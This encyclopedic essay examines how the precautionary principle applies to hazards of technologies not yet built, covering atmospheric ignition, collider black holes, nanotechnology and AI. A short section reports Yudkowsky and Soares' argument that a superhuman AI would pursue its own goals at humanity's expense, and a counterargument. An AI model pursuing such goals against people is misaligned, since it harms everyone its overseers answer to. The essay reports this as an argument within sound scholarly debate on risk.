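# Precaution toward hazards of technologies that do not yet exist

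## Precaution, and what it means for a hazard not to exist yet

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before scientists have established that the harm is real. It originated in German environmental legislation of the 1970s, and over the next two decades governments wrote it into treaties on the sea, the climate and biological diversity. Most of its applications concern things that already exist, such as pesticides or food additives, whose effects scientists can measure.

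People have also called for precaution against things that nobody had yet made, such as a bomb that might set fire to the atmosphere and an AI system beyond human control. A hypothetical hazard is a harm that would come from a thing or a use that does not yet exist, so nobody can observe an instance of it. It is much less clear what evidence could justify restraint against such a hazard than against a pesticide, and the standard formulations of the precautionary principle only partly help.

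### Two formulations and their four parts

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective protective measures. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) reports that more states have accepted this version than any other, including some of the more sceptical states, such as the United States.

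In January 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, to define the principle. They produced a more demanding text, which appears in full in Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998), *The Precautionary Principle*. It calls for precaution against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and for an open and democratic process that examines the alternatives, including doing nothing. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

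In 1999 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin found that most versions of the precautionary principle that prescribe action share the same structure. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) restates it as a conditional: if there is a threat, and the threat is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The four parts are the threat, the uncertainty, the action and the command. Anyone applying the principle has to specify each part, and the two texts specify them differently.

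| Part | What it settles | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Which harms count | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment |
| Uncertainty | How much evidence is enough | Something short of full certainty | Something short of fully established cause and effect |
| Action | What people should do | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after a look at alternatives |
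| Command | How binding the rule is | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Measures should follow |

"Uncertainty" here covers more than one condition. Decision theorists speak of risk when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, of uncertainty when only the outcomes are known, and of ignorance when even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Hypothetical hazards usually fall under uncertainty or ignorance. Once the evidence for a harm is conclusive, Sandin and colleagues call action against it prevention rather than precaution.

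### Weak and strong versions, and the evidential trigger

Writers commonly divide versions of the precautionary principle into weak and strong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats Rio as the weaker claim, since it only denies that uncertainty is a reason for inaction, while Wingspread emphasizes taking measures. A government could follow Rio's wording and still do nothing if it had another reason, such as expense. Sandin and colleagues dislike the labels because they think the two statements differ in kind, with Rio restricting which arguments people may use in a debate and Wingspread prescribing what to do.

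The strongest versions of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof, so an activity stays forbidden until its proponent has shown it to be safe. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea, proponents have to show safety only up to some threshold of evidence. On this account, the dispute is about where to set the threshold. Critics often take the requirement to mean proof of absolute safety, which nobody could supply for anything.

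Every version of the precautionary principle needs an evidential trigger, the least evidence of a hazard that must be present before the rule calls for action. Most versions do not specify one. Sandin and colleagues mention a 1985 Swedish chemicals law as a rare exception, because it required a "reasonable scientific foundation". They also insist that no authoritative version demands action without any evidence, though many complaints that the principle would forbid everything wrongly assume that it does.

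The most developed official answer is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Under its guidelines, officials must first identify a possible harmful effect and then obtain a scientific evaluation, as complete as the data allow. They may invoke the principle if the evaluation leaves the risk undetermined but gives "reasonable grounds for concern". They do not need proof of cause and effect, a measured dose-response relationship, or a probability of harm. A minority scientific opinion can be enough if those who hold it are recognised as credible.

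Philosophers have proposed other thresholds for precaution. David Resnik's version, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that a threat be plausible, meaning that there are scientific arguments for it. These can rest, for example, on analogy, precedent, coherence with what is known, or explanatory power. A threat can meet this standard and still be nearly impossible. Resnik's threshold is the easiest of these for a hypothetical hazard to meet, because one can argue by analogy without an existing example of the hazard.

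In the economist Alan Randall's scheme, evidence above some level E that an activity poses a threat worse than T calls for a remedy stronger than R. The three levels have to fit one another, so the evidence required depends on the threat and the remedy. He would accept weaker evidence when the remedy is likely to produce more knowledge. On that reasoning, a moratorium, a temporary halt that usually lasts until stated conditions are met, requires less evidence if research continues during it than if research stops too.

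The threshold for triggering precaution matters a good deal for technologies that do not yet exist. In *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* (2005), Steve Clarke argues that versions of the principle strong enough to restrict such technologies contradict themselves, and that weaker versions justify no restriction.

### An existing substance and a thing nobody has made

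A dispute over animal feed shows what regulators ordinarily have to work with. Farmers had for years given livestock low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. From the 1970s, many scientists argued that resistance could develop in the animals and pass to people, notably through food, leaving doctors without drugs they needed. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four of these additives, although nobody had yet proved the link. Two manufacturers, Pfizer and Alpharma, challenged the ban in court and lost in September 2002, according to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

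The evidence was contested, and the Union's own scientific committee had found it insufficient in the case of virginiamycin, Pfizer's product. But the uncertainty was about a causal link between things that already existed. Researchers could feed the drug to animals at different doses, sample the bacteria, and look for resistant strains in hospitals. The ban took the drug out of the feed, and ministers could lift it if it turned out to be a mistake.

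The European Commission divides risk assessment into four steps: identifying the hazard, characterising it (chiefly by relating dose to effect), estimating who is exposed and how much, and combining these into an overall estimate of risk. When data are thin, toxicologists often take the exposure level found acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, to get a level acceptable for people. An assessor can identify a hypothetical hazard by describing the harm, but has little to work with in the later steps because there is no dose and no exposed population. A safety factor doesn't help, because there is no measured exposure level to divide.

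Shifting the burden of proof decides who loses when evidence is missing, but it does not produce the evidence. In the European Union, consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle*. Authorities acting under the principle may instead require the producer, case by case, to prove the absence of danger. This works because the producer has a product to test. If nobody has built the technology yet, its proponents are no better placed to prove it safe than its critics are to prove it dangerous.

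Precautionary measures are also supposed to be provisional. The Commission wants officials to keep reviewing them as research proceeds, which assumes that the research can be done without causing the harm. For some hypothetical hazards, however, the most convincing proof would be to create the hazard, a difficulty this report calls the demonstration dilemma.

In the feed case, the court also held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", a phrase that *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes from the judgment. There must be a real risk, with some probability of harm. This need not rule out precaution toward technologies that have not been built. The judges objected to conjecture that no one had scientifically verified, and scientists can test some claims about a technology before it exists, as when a physicist checks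 a calculation about a machine that has never run.

The court accepted a fairly indirect inference when it upheld the Council's ban on Alpharma's product, bacitracin zinc. The Council had not asked the scientific committee about the product and had relied on what was known about other antibiotics in its class. So evidence about related things can sometimes substitute for evidence about the thing itself. The ruling does not settle how close the relation has to be for technologies, a question that comes up in nearly every case of a hypothetical hazard.

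### Four ways of not existing yet

How much indirect evidence there is depends on what exactly is missing. Four situations recur.

Sometimes no one can build the technology at all. Molecular nanotechnology, in the form that alarmed people, would consist of tiny machines that assemble copies of themselves from the material around them. Engineers have described such machines on paper but have not been able to make one. Mirror bacteria would be living cells made of molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones. Chemists have made some of these molecules but no cell. In such cases the evidence has to come from studying the design, and a sceptic can always doubt that the design would work. The eventual machine or organism may also differ from the one on paper, which makes it harder to give an accurate warning.

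A particle collider, which smashes beams of subatomic particles together, is a different case because it can be finished before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Its builders know its energy and the particles it will use, and the only unknown is what will happen when they switch it on. Physicists can try to calculate this. They can also look for a natural analogue, a process in nature similar enough to the planned technology that its history bears on the technology's safety. The decision to switch the machine on has a date, after which the question is settled. The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air was similar. Physicists had no bomb when they first raised it, but they could specify the explosion well enough to ask what it would do.

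In other cases, a technique works but its dangerous product has not been made. By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms, a method called recombinant DNA, and they worried that it might produce a microbe that could carry disease out of the laboratory. In such cases, researchers can do experiments that approach the feared product behind containment, meaning physical or biological barriers that keep it from spreading. Halting the work as a precaution, however, sacrifices the method's harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Human germline editing, which alters embryos in ways their descendants would inherit, and solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, also belong here, although what doesn't yet exist is a use of the tools more than an object.

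Millions of people already use weaker versions of future AI systems, and researchers can test them closely. These versions are predecessor systems, from which people try to infer the properties of later ones. They provide plenty of evidence, but its relevance to a later system depends on which properties carry over. There may also be no single date when a dangerous system is first switched on. A series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, can reach a dangerous level before people have agreed where that level lies.

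A technology can move between these situations. When the mathematician Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that machines might one day take control, such machines were in roughly the same situation as self-copying nanotechnology is now.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British writer David Collingridge described the problem with waiting for evidence of harm in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still change its course easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in the technology, people have arranged their daily lives around it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

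The precautionary principle can be read as one response, which is to act on weaker evidence while action is still easy. Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that people can easily correct later, so that ignorance at the start does less damage. This is sensible for most technologies, but it fails for a harm that runs to completion the first time it occurs, because there is no later chance to correct the decision.

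The dilemma varies across hypothetical hazards. Self-copying nanotechnology fits the early stage almost perfectly, because there is no industry to disrupt and very little evidence to judge it by. A finished collider presents a different problem, since its builders understand the machine thoroughly but have already spent the money. AI presents both problems, because businesses depend on the present systems while the properties of later ones remain in dispute.

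### The cases

In each of eight cases, scientists or others warned of a serious harm before the thing, or the use of it, existed.

| Case | Feared harm | What existed when the warning came | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | A nuclear explosion starts a fusion reaction that spreads through the air | A theory of the bomb, no device | Physical calculation |
| Colliders | Collisions produce a black hole or exotic matter that destroys the Earth | A machine built or nearly built, not yet run | Calculation and natural analogues |
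| Nanotechnology | Self-copying machines consume living things | Designs on paper | Design studies |
| Mirror bacteria | Mirror-image cells evade immune defences and spread | Some mirror-image molecules, no cell | Design studies |
| Recombinant DNA | Altered microbes escape and cause disease | A working technique | Contained experiments |
| Solar geoengineering | Disrupted rainfall, or sudden warming if the cooling stops | Proposals and climate models, no deployment | Climate models and volcanic eruptions as natural analogues, with only a few very small outdoor trials |
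| Human germline editing | Damage to edited children that their descendants inherit | A tool that worked in cells and animal embryos | A first forbidden use |
| AI | Catastrophe through loss of human control or through misuse | Simple computers at the first warnings, capable predecessors at recent ones | Observation of predecessors and deliberate construction of harmful traits |

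## What the bare possibility of catastrophe can justify

The minimal case against a technology that does not yet exist is that it could cause a catastrophe. People can argue this about any hypothetical hazard because it requires no observation, and it is usually the first argument made. If possibility alone were enough to justify precaution, nobody would need evidence that is harder to gather. Most philosophers who have studied the question think it is not enough, because precautions could also cause a catastrophe, and the same reasoning would then count against taking them.

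### The catastrophe principle

The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection in 2002. As Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, recount, he analysed the precautionary principle much as Sandin had, into a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. He then examined an extreme version, which he called the catastrophe principle. Its damage condition is a catastrophe. Its knowledge condition is that the catastrophe is epistemically possible, meaning that nothing anyone knows rules it out. Applied to a new machine, the reasoning runs as follows:

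1. If an activity could, for all anyone knows, lead to a catastrophe, people ought to prevent the activity.
2. Building the machine could, for all anyone knows, lead to a catastrophe.
3. So people ought to ban the machine.

Manson's objection keeps the first premise and turns it on the ban:

4. Banning the machine could also, for all anyone knows, lead to a catastrophe.
5. So people ought not to ban the machine.

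Premise 4 is easy to assert, since a plague might come a century from now that only this machine could have stopped. Manson's objection parallels a well-known reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal suffering is reason enough to believe in God. Critics of the wager answer that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe in order to avoid punishment, in which case belief carries the same threat as unbelief.

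The contradiction is easiest to see when the two choices are set against two ways the world might be.

| | The machine is the danger | Lacking the machine is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| **Abstain** | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Each row contains a catastrophe, so the principle forbids both building and abstaining. A sensible choice would depend on which column is more likely, and bare possibility provides no information about that. Adding a proviso that the ban must not itself risk a catastrophe doesn't help, because no ban could satisfy it and the principle would never apply.

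Steve Clarke based his 2005 argument on this objection, in reply to people who cited catastrophic scenarios as grounds for halting or restricting research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Examples of contradictory advice are easy to construct for all three fields. A ban on genetic engineering might prevent an artificial plague, but it might also prevent the development of a vaccine against a natural one. A ban on AI or nanotechnology might likewise remove the danger along with some unknown means of rescue. Advocates of restriction therefore face a dilemma, because a strong version of the principle gives contradictory advice, while a weaker version, such as Rio's, avoids the contradiction but does not support the restrictions.

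Clarke drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as well as on Manson. Sunstein criticized a principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Every course of action, including regulation, carries some such risk, so the principle forbids everything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replied that Sunstein assumes both that any risk at all will trigger the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are typically about equal. The first assumption doesn't hold if the principle is confined to catastrophes. The second is often false, but someone who knows only what is possible can't show that it is false in a particular case.

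Turner and Hartzell quote an early version of the principle from the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted people to heed predictions of doom more than predictions of bliss. His rule favours restraint when a disaster is feared on one side and a benefit is hoped for on the other, but it cannot settle Manson's case, where there is a prediction of doom on each side.

### When the worst case should decide

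In 2006, Stephen Gardiner responded by limiting where the principle applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, because 6 is better than 5, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

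Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, argued that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes and care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes considered must be in some adequate sense "realistic", so that only credible threats count.

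The fourth condition answers Manson's objection. Without it, both rows of the table have catastrophe as their worst outcome, so maximin cannot rank them. The condition excludes a catastrophe that someone has merely imagined, and if only one row still contains a catastrophe, maximin selects the other. But Gardiner did not say what makes an outcome realistic, and calling it "credible" does not explain this either.

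The second condition is also harder to meet for new technologies than for Gardiner's main example, climate change. Catriona McKinnon, who defends precaution about the climate, calls the worst result of acting "Unnecessary Expenditure" and the worst result of not acting "Methane Nightmare". People can tolerate wasted money, but a long ban on genetic engineering or advanced AI might mean forgoing treatments for fatal diseases, which would be a serious loss to patients. Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition as meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Human extinction is the obvious candidate, so on his interpretation even a ban that forgoes such treatments could meet the condition.

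Philosophers have since tended to defend this kind of restricted principle. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe that writers often deny that there could be a single overarching precautionary principle, but that more and more of them advocate one for catastrophes alone.

Daniel Steel addresses the contradiction more directly with a two-part rule of proportionality. The first part is consistency, which Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, summarises as the demand that the cure not be worse than the disease. This means that anyone proposing a ban must judge it by the same standards of harm and evidence that they applied to the technology. If those standards also rule out the ban, they cannot justify it. The second part, efficiency, requires minimising the harmful side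 effects of precautionary measures.

Consistency turns Manson's objection into a test of how much evidence of catastrophe should trigger a ban. If a bare possibility is enough, every ban fails, because the ban itself might cause one. If the trigger requires more, a ban can pass, provided that nobody has comparable evidence that the ban would cause a catastrophe. Proportionality also brings in remedies other than permanent abstention. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, and arranging in advance to repair it. It is hard to imagine a two-year delay causing a catastrophe, but easier to imagine a permanent ban causing one.

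Steel also answers the other half of Clarke's dilemma. He treats weak versions of the precautionary principle, like Rio, as constraints on the rules by which governments decide, requiring that scientific uncertainty not paralyse a decision in the face of serious harm. A ministry that refused to consider any hazard without a measured probability would violate this constraint. Rio therefore has some force, but it doesn't require the ministry to restrict AI or anything else, so Clarke is still right that the restriction needs other support.

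All these replies depend on a minimum standard of plausibility. Hopster says that every scholar working on the principle accepts one, and he discusses how it combines with the common idea that a greater catastrophe requires less evidence. A hazard has to meet the minimum before its severity can count. If higher stakes could lower the standard without limit, a sufficiently terrible story would need no evidence. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G telephone networks will damage people's health. The imagined harm is enormous, but there seems to be no credible scientific basis for it, so its size doesn't affect the decision. Opponents of solar geoengineering would likewise have to show good grounds for taking catastrophic harm seriously before they could argue that limited evidence is enough.

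It is hard to set the minimum level of evidence. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the principle demands too much, it no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, which is where people wanted to use it. Even when a probability is available, someone has to decide how far to trust it. Hopster gives the example of a climate projection that gives the West Antarctic ice sheet an 18% chance of starting to collapse by 2050. The model behind the figure may be inadequate, and two critics of the principle, J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson, argue that its defenders have no clear way to combine the 18% with doubts about the model. Hopster thinks the problem can be solved. He would reserve the precautionary principle for cases where the evidence is obscure but the possibility is real, and prefers cost-benefit analysis where probabilities and outcomes are clear.

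### Hansson's tests for arguments from possibility

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks which arguments from possibility deserve attention even when nobody can estimate a probability. He takes his examples from nanotechnology, whose critics and enthusiasts both based arguments on devices that no one knew how to build. He calls this kind of reasoning a mere possibility argument: A can lead to B, B should not happen, so A should not happen. Enthusiasts use the reverse argument, in which B is good, so A should happen.

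Some arguments of this form are reasonable. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. The example is persuasive partly because everyone knows what a loaded pistol does and the visitor loses nothing by stopping. The possibility that nanodevices carrying drugs to a diseased organ might prove toxic after many years is a much less persuasive reason to oppose research on them, since they might also cure people whom present treatments cannot.

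Anyone can produce an unlimited number of arguments from the bare possibility of catastrophe. For example, almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, so that possibility is no reason to choose one action over another. Hansson proposes two tests to rule out such arguments.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect of the same technology that is at least as plausible and important. For example, critics had warned that armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack. If such robots are possible, governments could also use them to gather intelligence, and reliable intelligence might make war less likely. A critic could answer that terrorists would use the robots too, and a defender could reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson leaves this dispute open. He values the test because it makes both sides examine their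 assumptions.

The test of alternative causes is whether the harm is just as plausible without the technology. Hansson applies it to the fear of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and those without. Similar divides already exist in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any useful new technology would probably produce another. The fear may be justified, but it gives no reason to single out nanotechnology.

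The tests apply equally to the catastrophes that people attribute to a ban. Hansson considers the claim that the world needs nanotechnology because it could provide cheap desalination. Unless someone can credibly outline how nanotechnology would do so, biotechnology or something else might solve the problem just as well, so the claim supports at most research in general. The argument that a ban could block the only machine capable of stopping a plague fails for the same reason. Anyone who makes this argument would have to explain why that machine would stop the plague and why nothing else could.

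### The pencil

In physics, the worry that precaution might forbid everything arose from an argument about error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report gives a minute probability of disaster, the chance of a mistake in the report may be far larger, so people should not take the figure at face value. But any argument can contain a mistake, including an argument that some trivial act is harmless, so nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. If a remaining doubt is enough to count against a particle collider, it seems to count against dropping a pencil too.

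They answer that the doubt about the pencil applies equally to both choices. There is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would do so. The expected losses cancel, so the bare possibility of catastrophe gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil.

"Just as likely" is arguably itself a guess, and with such stakes the slightest inequality could matter. Ord and colleagues count the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths, the world population when they wrote. A difference of one in a billion between the two probabilities would then amount to at least 6.5 expected deaths. But nobody has any reason to think that one possibility is more likely than the other, so the difference cannot favour either choice. Hansson's version of the reply avoids the guess by requiring only that the two possibilities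 be indistinguishable in plausibility, which people can judge without assigning a probability to either.

A mechanism, a chain of causes leading from the activity to the harm, removes this balance. An explanation of how a machine would cause a disaster is a reason to worry about building it, but not automatically a reason to worry about leaving it unbuilt.

### From "if" to "then"

Some critics think that discussing such scenarios does harm even when nobody acts on them. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised both supporters and opponents of human enhancement, the use of technology to remove people's physical and mental limits. In his view, both sides construct an incredible future, treat it as established, and only then argue about whether it would be good.

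The slip happens when a writer says, in a single sentence, that certain consequences will follow if molecular nanotechnology is possible, and then that society must prepare for them now. The writer has dropped the condition, although nobody has shown that it holds. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about Nordmann's argument, quotes his further complaint that ethical concern is "a scarce resource", so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way.

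Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. On this view, a sufficiently severe outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very improbable.

Roache is right that an improbable outcome can still deserve attention, since people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn. If severity could make up for a complete lack of evidence, her reply would lead back to the catastrophe principle. Nordmann's complaint works best against arguments that introduce a condition with "if" and then treat it as already met. It does not apply to someone who continues to treat the condition as uncertain and gives reasons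 to think it might be met. Both positions therefore need some account of when a possibility has enough support to be taken seriously.

### Three thresholds

The literature suggests at least three levels at which to set the minimum. The decisive test of each level is whether a catastrophe caused by the ban would meet it as easily as one caused by the technology.

| Threshold | What someone has to provide | Does an imagined catastrophe from the ban pass too? |
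|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | A story that does not contradict itself | Always |
| Consistent with known science | A story that breaks no established law or finding | Nearly always |
| Specified mechanism | Causal steps from the activity to the harm, stated clearly enough for others to examine | Only if someone can supply comparable steps from the ban to a harm |

Any conceivable catastrophe triggers the catastrophe principle, which fails for the reason Manson gave. Even a strong advocate of precaution can reject it. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read argues that ignorance strengthens the case for action, because the worst case may be worse when people know less. He would avoid some new forms of pollution even without evidence of harm. Yet he too denies that the precautionary principle must address every logically possible threat, and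 his case for acting on the climate assumes that science indicates a real possibility of very great harm.

Requiring catastrophe scenarios to be consistent with known science excludes a few, such as a weapon that draws unlimited energy from nothing, but leaves far too many. The laws of nature allow a future plague that a banned technology would have stopped, and they allow almost any other disaster that someone might attribute to a ban.

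Requiring a mechanism is the first of these thresholds to avoid the contradiction. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version of the principle that applies when there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading from an activity to a catastrophe. A ban can still fail the same test if someone describes an equally good mechanism by which the ban would cause a disaster. But they have to find that mechanism, and others can dispute its steps, so the conflict becomes an ordinary disagreement about evidence.

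Even if every step in a hazard's mechanism is possible, the whole chain may be extremely improbable, so identifying a mechanism justifies further investigation more readily than a permanent ban. Requiring a mechanism also misses harms whose mechanism nobody has thought of. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators from the 1930s, but chemists didn't explain how these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974.

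For harms of that sort, Hansson offers a partial substitute. The procedure in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011) starts with a search for possibilities that point in different directions, then evaluates them scientifically, which may refute some or make them more specific. The two tests come next. The fourth step is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by asking whether the technology is novel, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. The last is to look for a course of action that people could still defend afterwards. The criteria for seriousness would draw attention to a gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for decades, even before anyone understood the chemistry. They are a rough guide to where to look, since many harmless things are novel and widespread.

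### Two arguments about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI made with present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international halt to its development. Their argument easily passes the first two thresholds, and they make a serious attempt at the third. In their account, developers train AI systems rather than design them in detail, so they do not choose the systems' goals. A sufficiently capable system would pursue its goals at human expense, by taking resources that people need to live. The last step is the least specific, since Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that nobody can predict how such a system would defeat humanity, just as a weak chess player cannot predict the moves by which a strong program will win. But chess players have seen strong programs win, and the comparison assumes that the AI would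 have a similar advantage in the world at large.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the conclusion. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals that nobody intended, as speculative. They argue that firms would not give a system control over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work, where badly mistaken goals would show up. Evidence could count for or against this claim, since it is about how companies behave and what tests reveal.

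They also argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate control of it and create single points of failure, leaving society less able to withstand accidents and attacks. This objection is more substantial than the imagined rescue from a plague, because they explain how the restriction would cause the harm. It is a weaker objection to a halt that binds everyone, since no organisation would then have the technology to itself.

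## Calculation and natural analogues: atmospheric ignition and collider black holes

Before anyone builds a device, physicists can sometimes work out whether it would cause a catastrophe through a specified mechanism. They tried this for atomic bombs and particle colliders, but both feared processes involved something nobody had measured.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, the physicists planning the American atomic bomb asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. A fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, would heat the air around it enough to make some light nuclei fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the nearby air to the same temperature, fusion could spread around the world.

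Edward Teller, who had raised the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, later gave it to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe recalled this in a 1991 interview, quoted by the user undefined314 on Physics Forums. Bethe thought Konopinski's work had settled the matter. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in LA-602, a classified report from 1946, the year after the first bomb test.

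They compare the energy that a patch of hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses, mainly through escaping X-rays, which fast electrons emit as they pass nuclei. The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Both processes depend on pairs of particles meeting, so denser air speeds them up equally, and their ratio depends mainly on temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high. Even then, energy loss exceeded energy gain at every temperature. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and found it "disquieting" that it fell quickly as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb far larger than any then planned could reach that temperature, and it would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air. In a fireball that size, electrons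 would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would raise the safety factor.

The safety factor of 1.6 came from an assumption that favoured ignition, so it is less alarming than it would be as a best estimate. The physicists did not need to know the real fusion rate, as long as it was no higher than the one they assumed. But this method does not protect against a process that the calculation leaves out. In their report, the three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

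The common claim that scientists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the former director of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. Compton's 1956 memoir describes the alarm but doesn't give the number, and Bethe later denied there had ever been such a chance. LA-602 does not contain a probability, and one can't be derived from its energy balance alone. Compton may have meant a limit on the risk he would accept, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

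### Three fears about colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suggest that the public alarm began when the physicist Frank Wilczek, in *Scientific American*, compared one possible product of the collisions to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), considered three of them.

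The product Wilczek had mentioned was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks alongside the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it. If it then became negative again by capturing electrons, it could repeat the process until it had converted the whole Earth. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, their preferred charge to be negative, and the collider to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely.

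Another fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The third fear was that a collision would create a black hole that swallowed the matter around it. For RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues dismissed this by calculation alone. They found that even if all of a collision's energy ended up in an unrealistically small space, gravity would be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole. They could not dismiss vacuum decay as easily, because theory gave no firm limit on the energy needed to start it, so they looked for evidence in nature.

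### Cosmic rays as a natural analogue

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei. They have been striking one another, and stars and planets, for billions of years, sometimes with far more energy than any accelerator can provide. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to assess whether accelerators could trigger vacuum decay. According to Jaffe and colleagues, Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had occurred in the part of the universe close enough for the effects to have reached us already.

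RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If none of the natural collisions between iron nuclei had started a decay, the chance that RHIC would start one was at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, so counting only their collisions gives a weaker limit of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. A separate difficulty, discussed in the next section, is that nobody would have survived a decay to report it.

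The same reasoning applies to the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and that those hitting the Sun, which has a larger surface, had produced the equivalent of about a billion.

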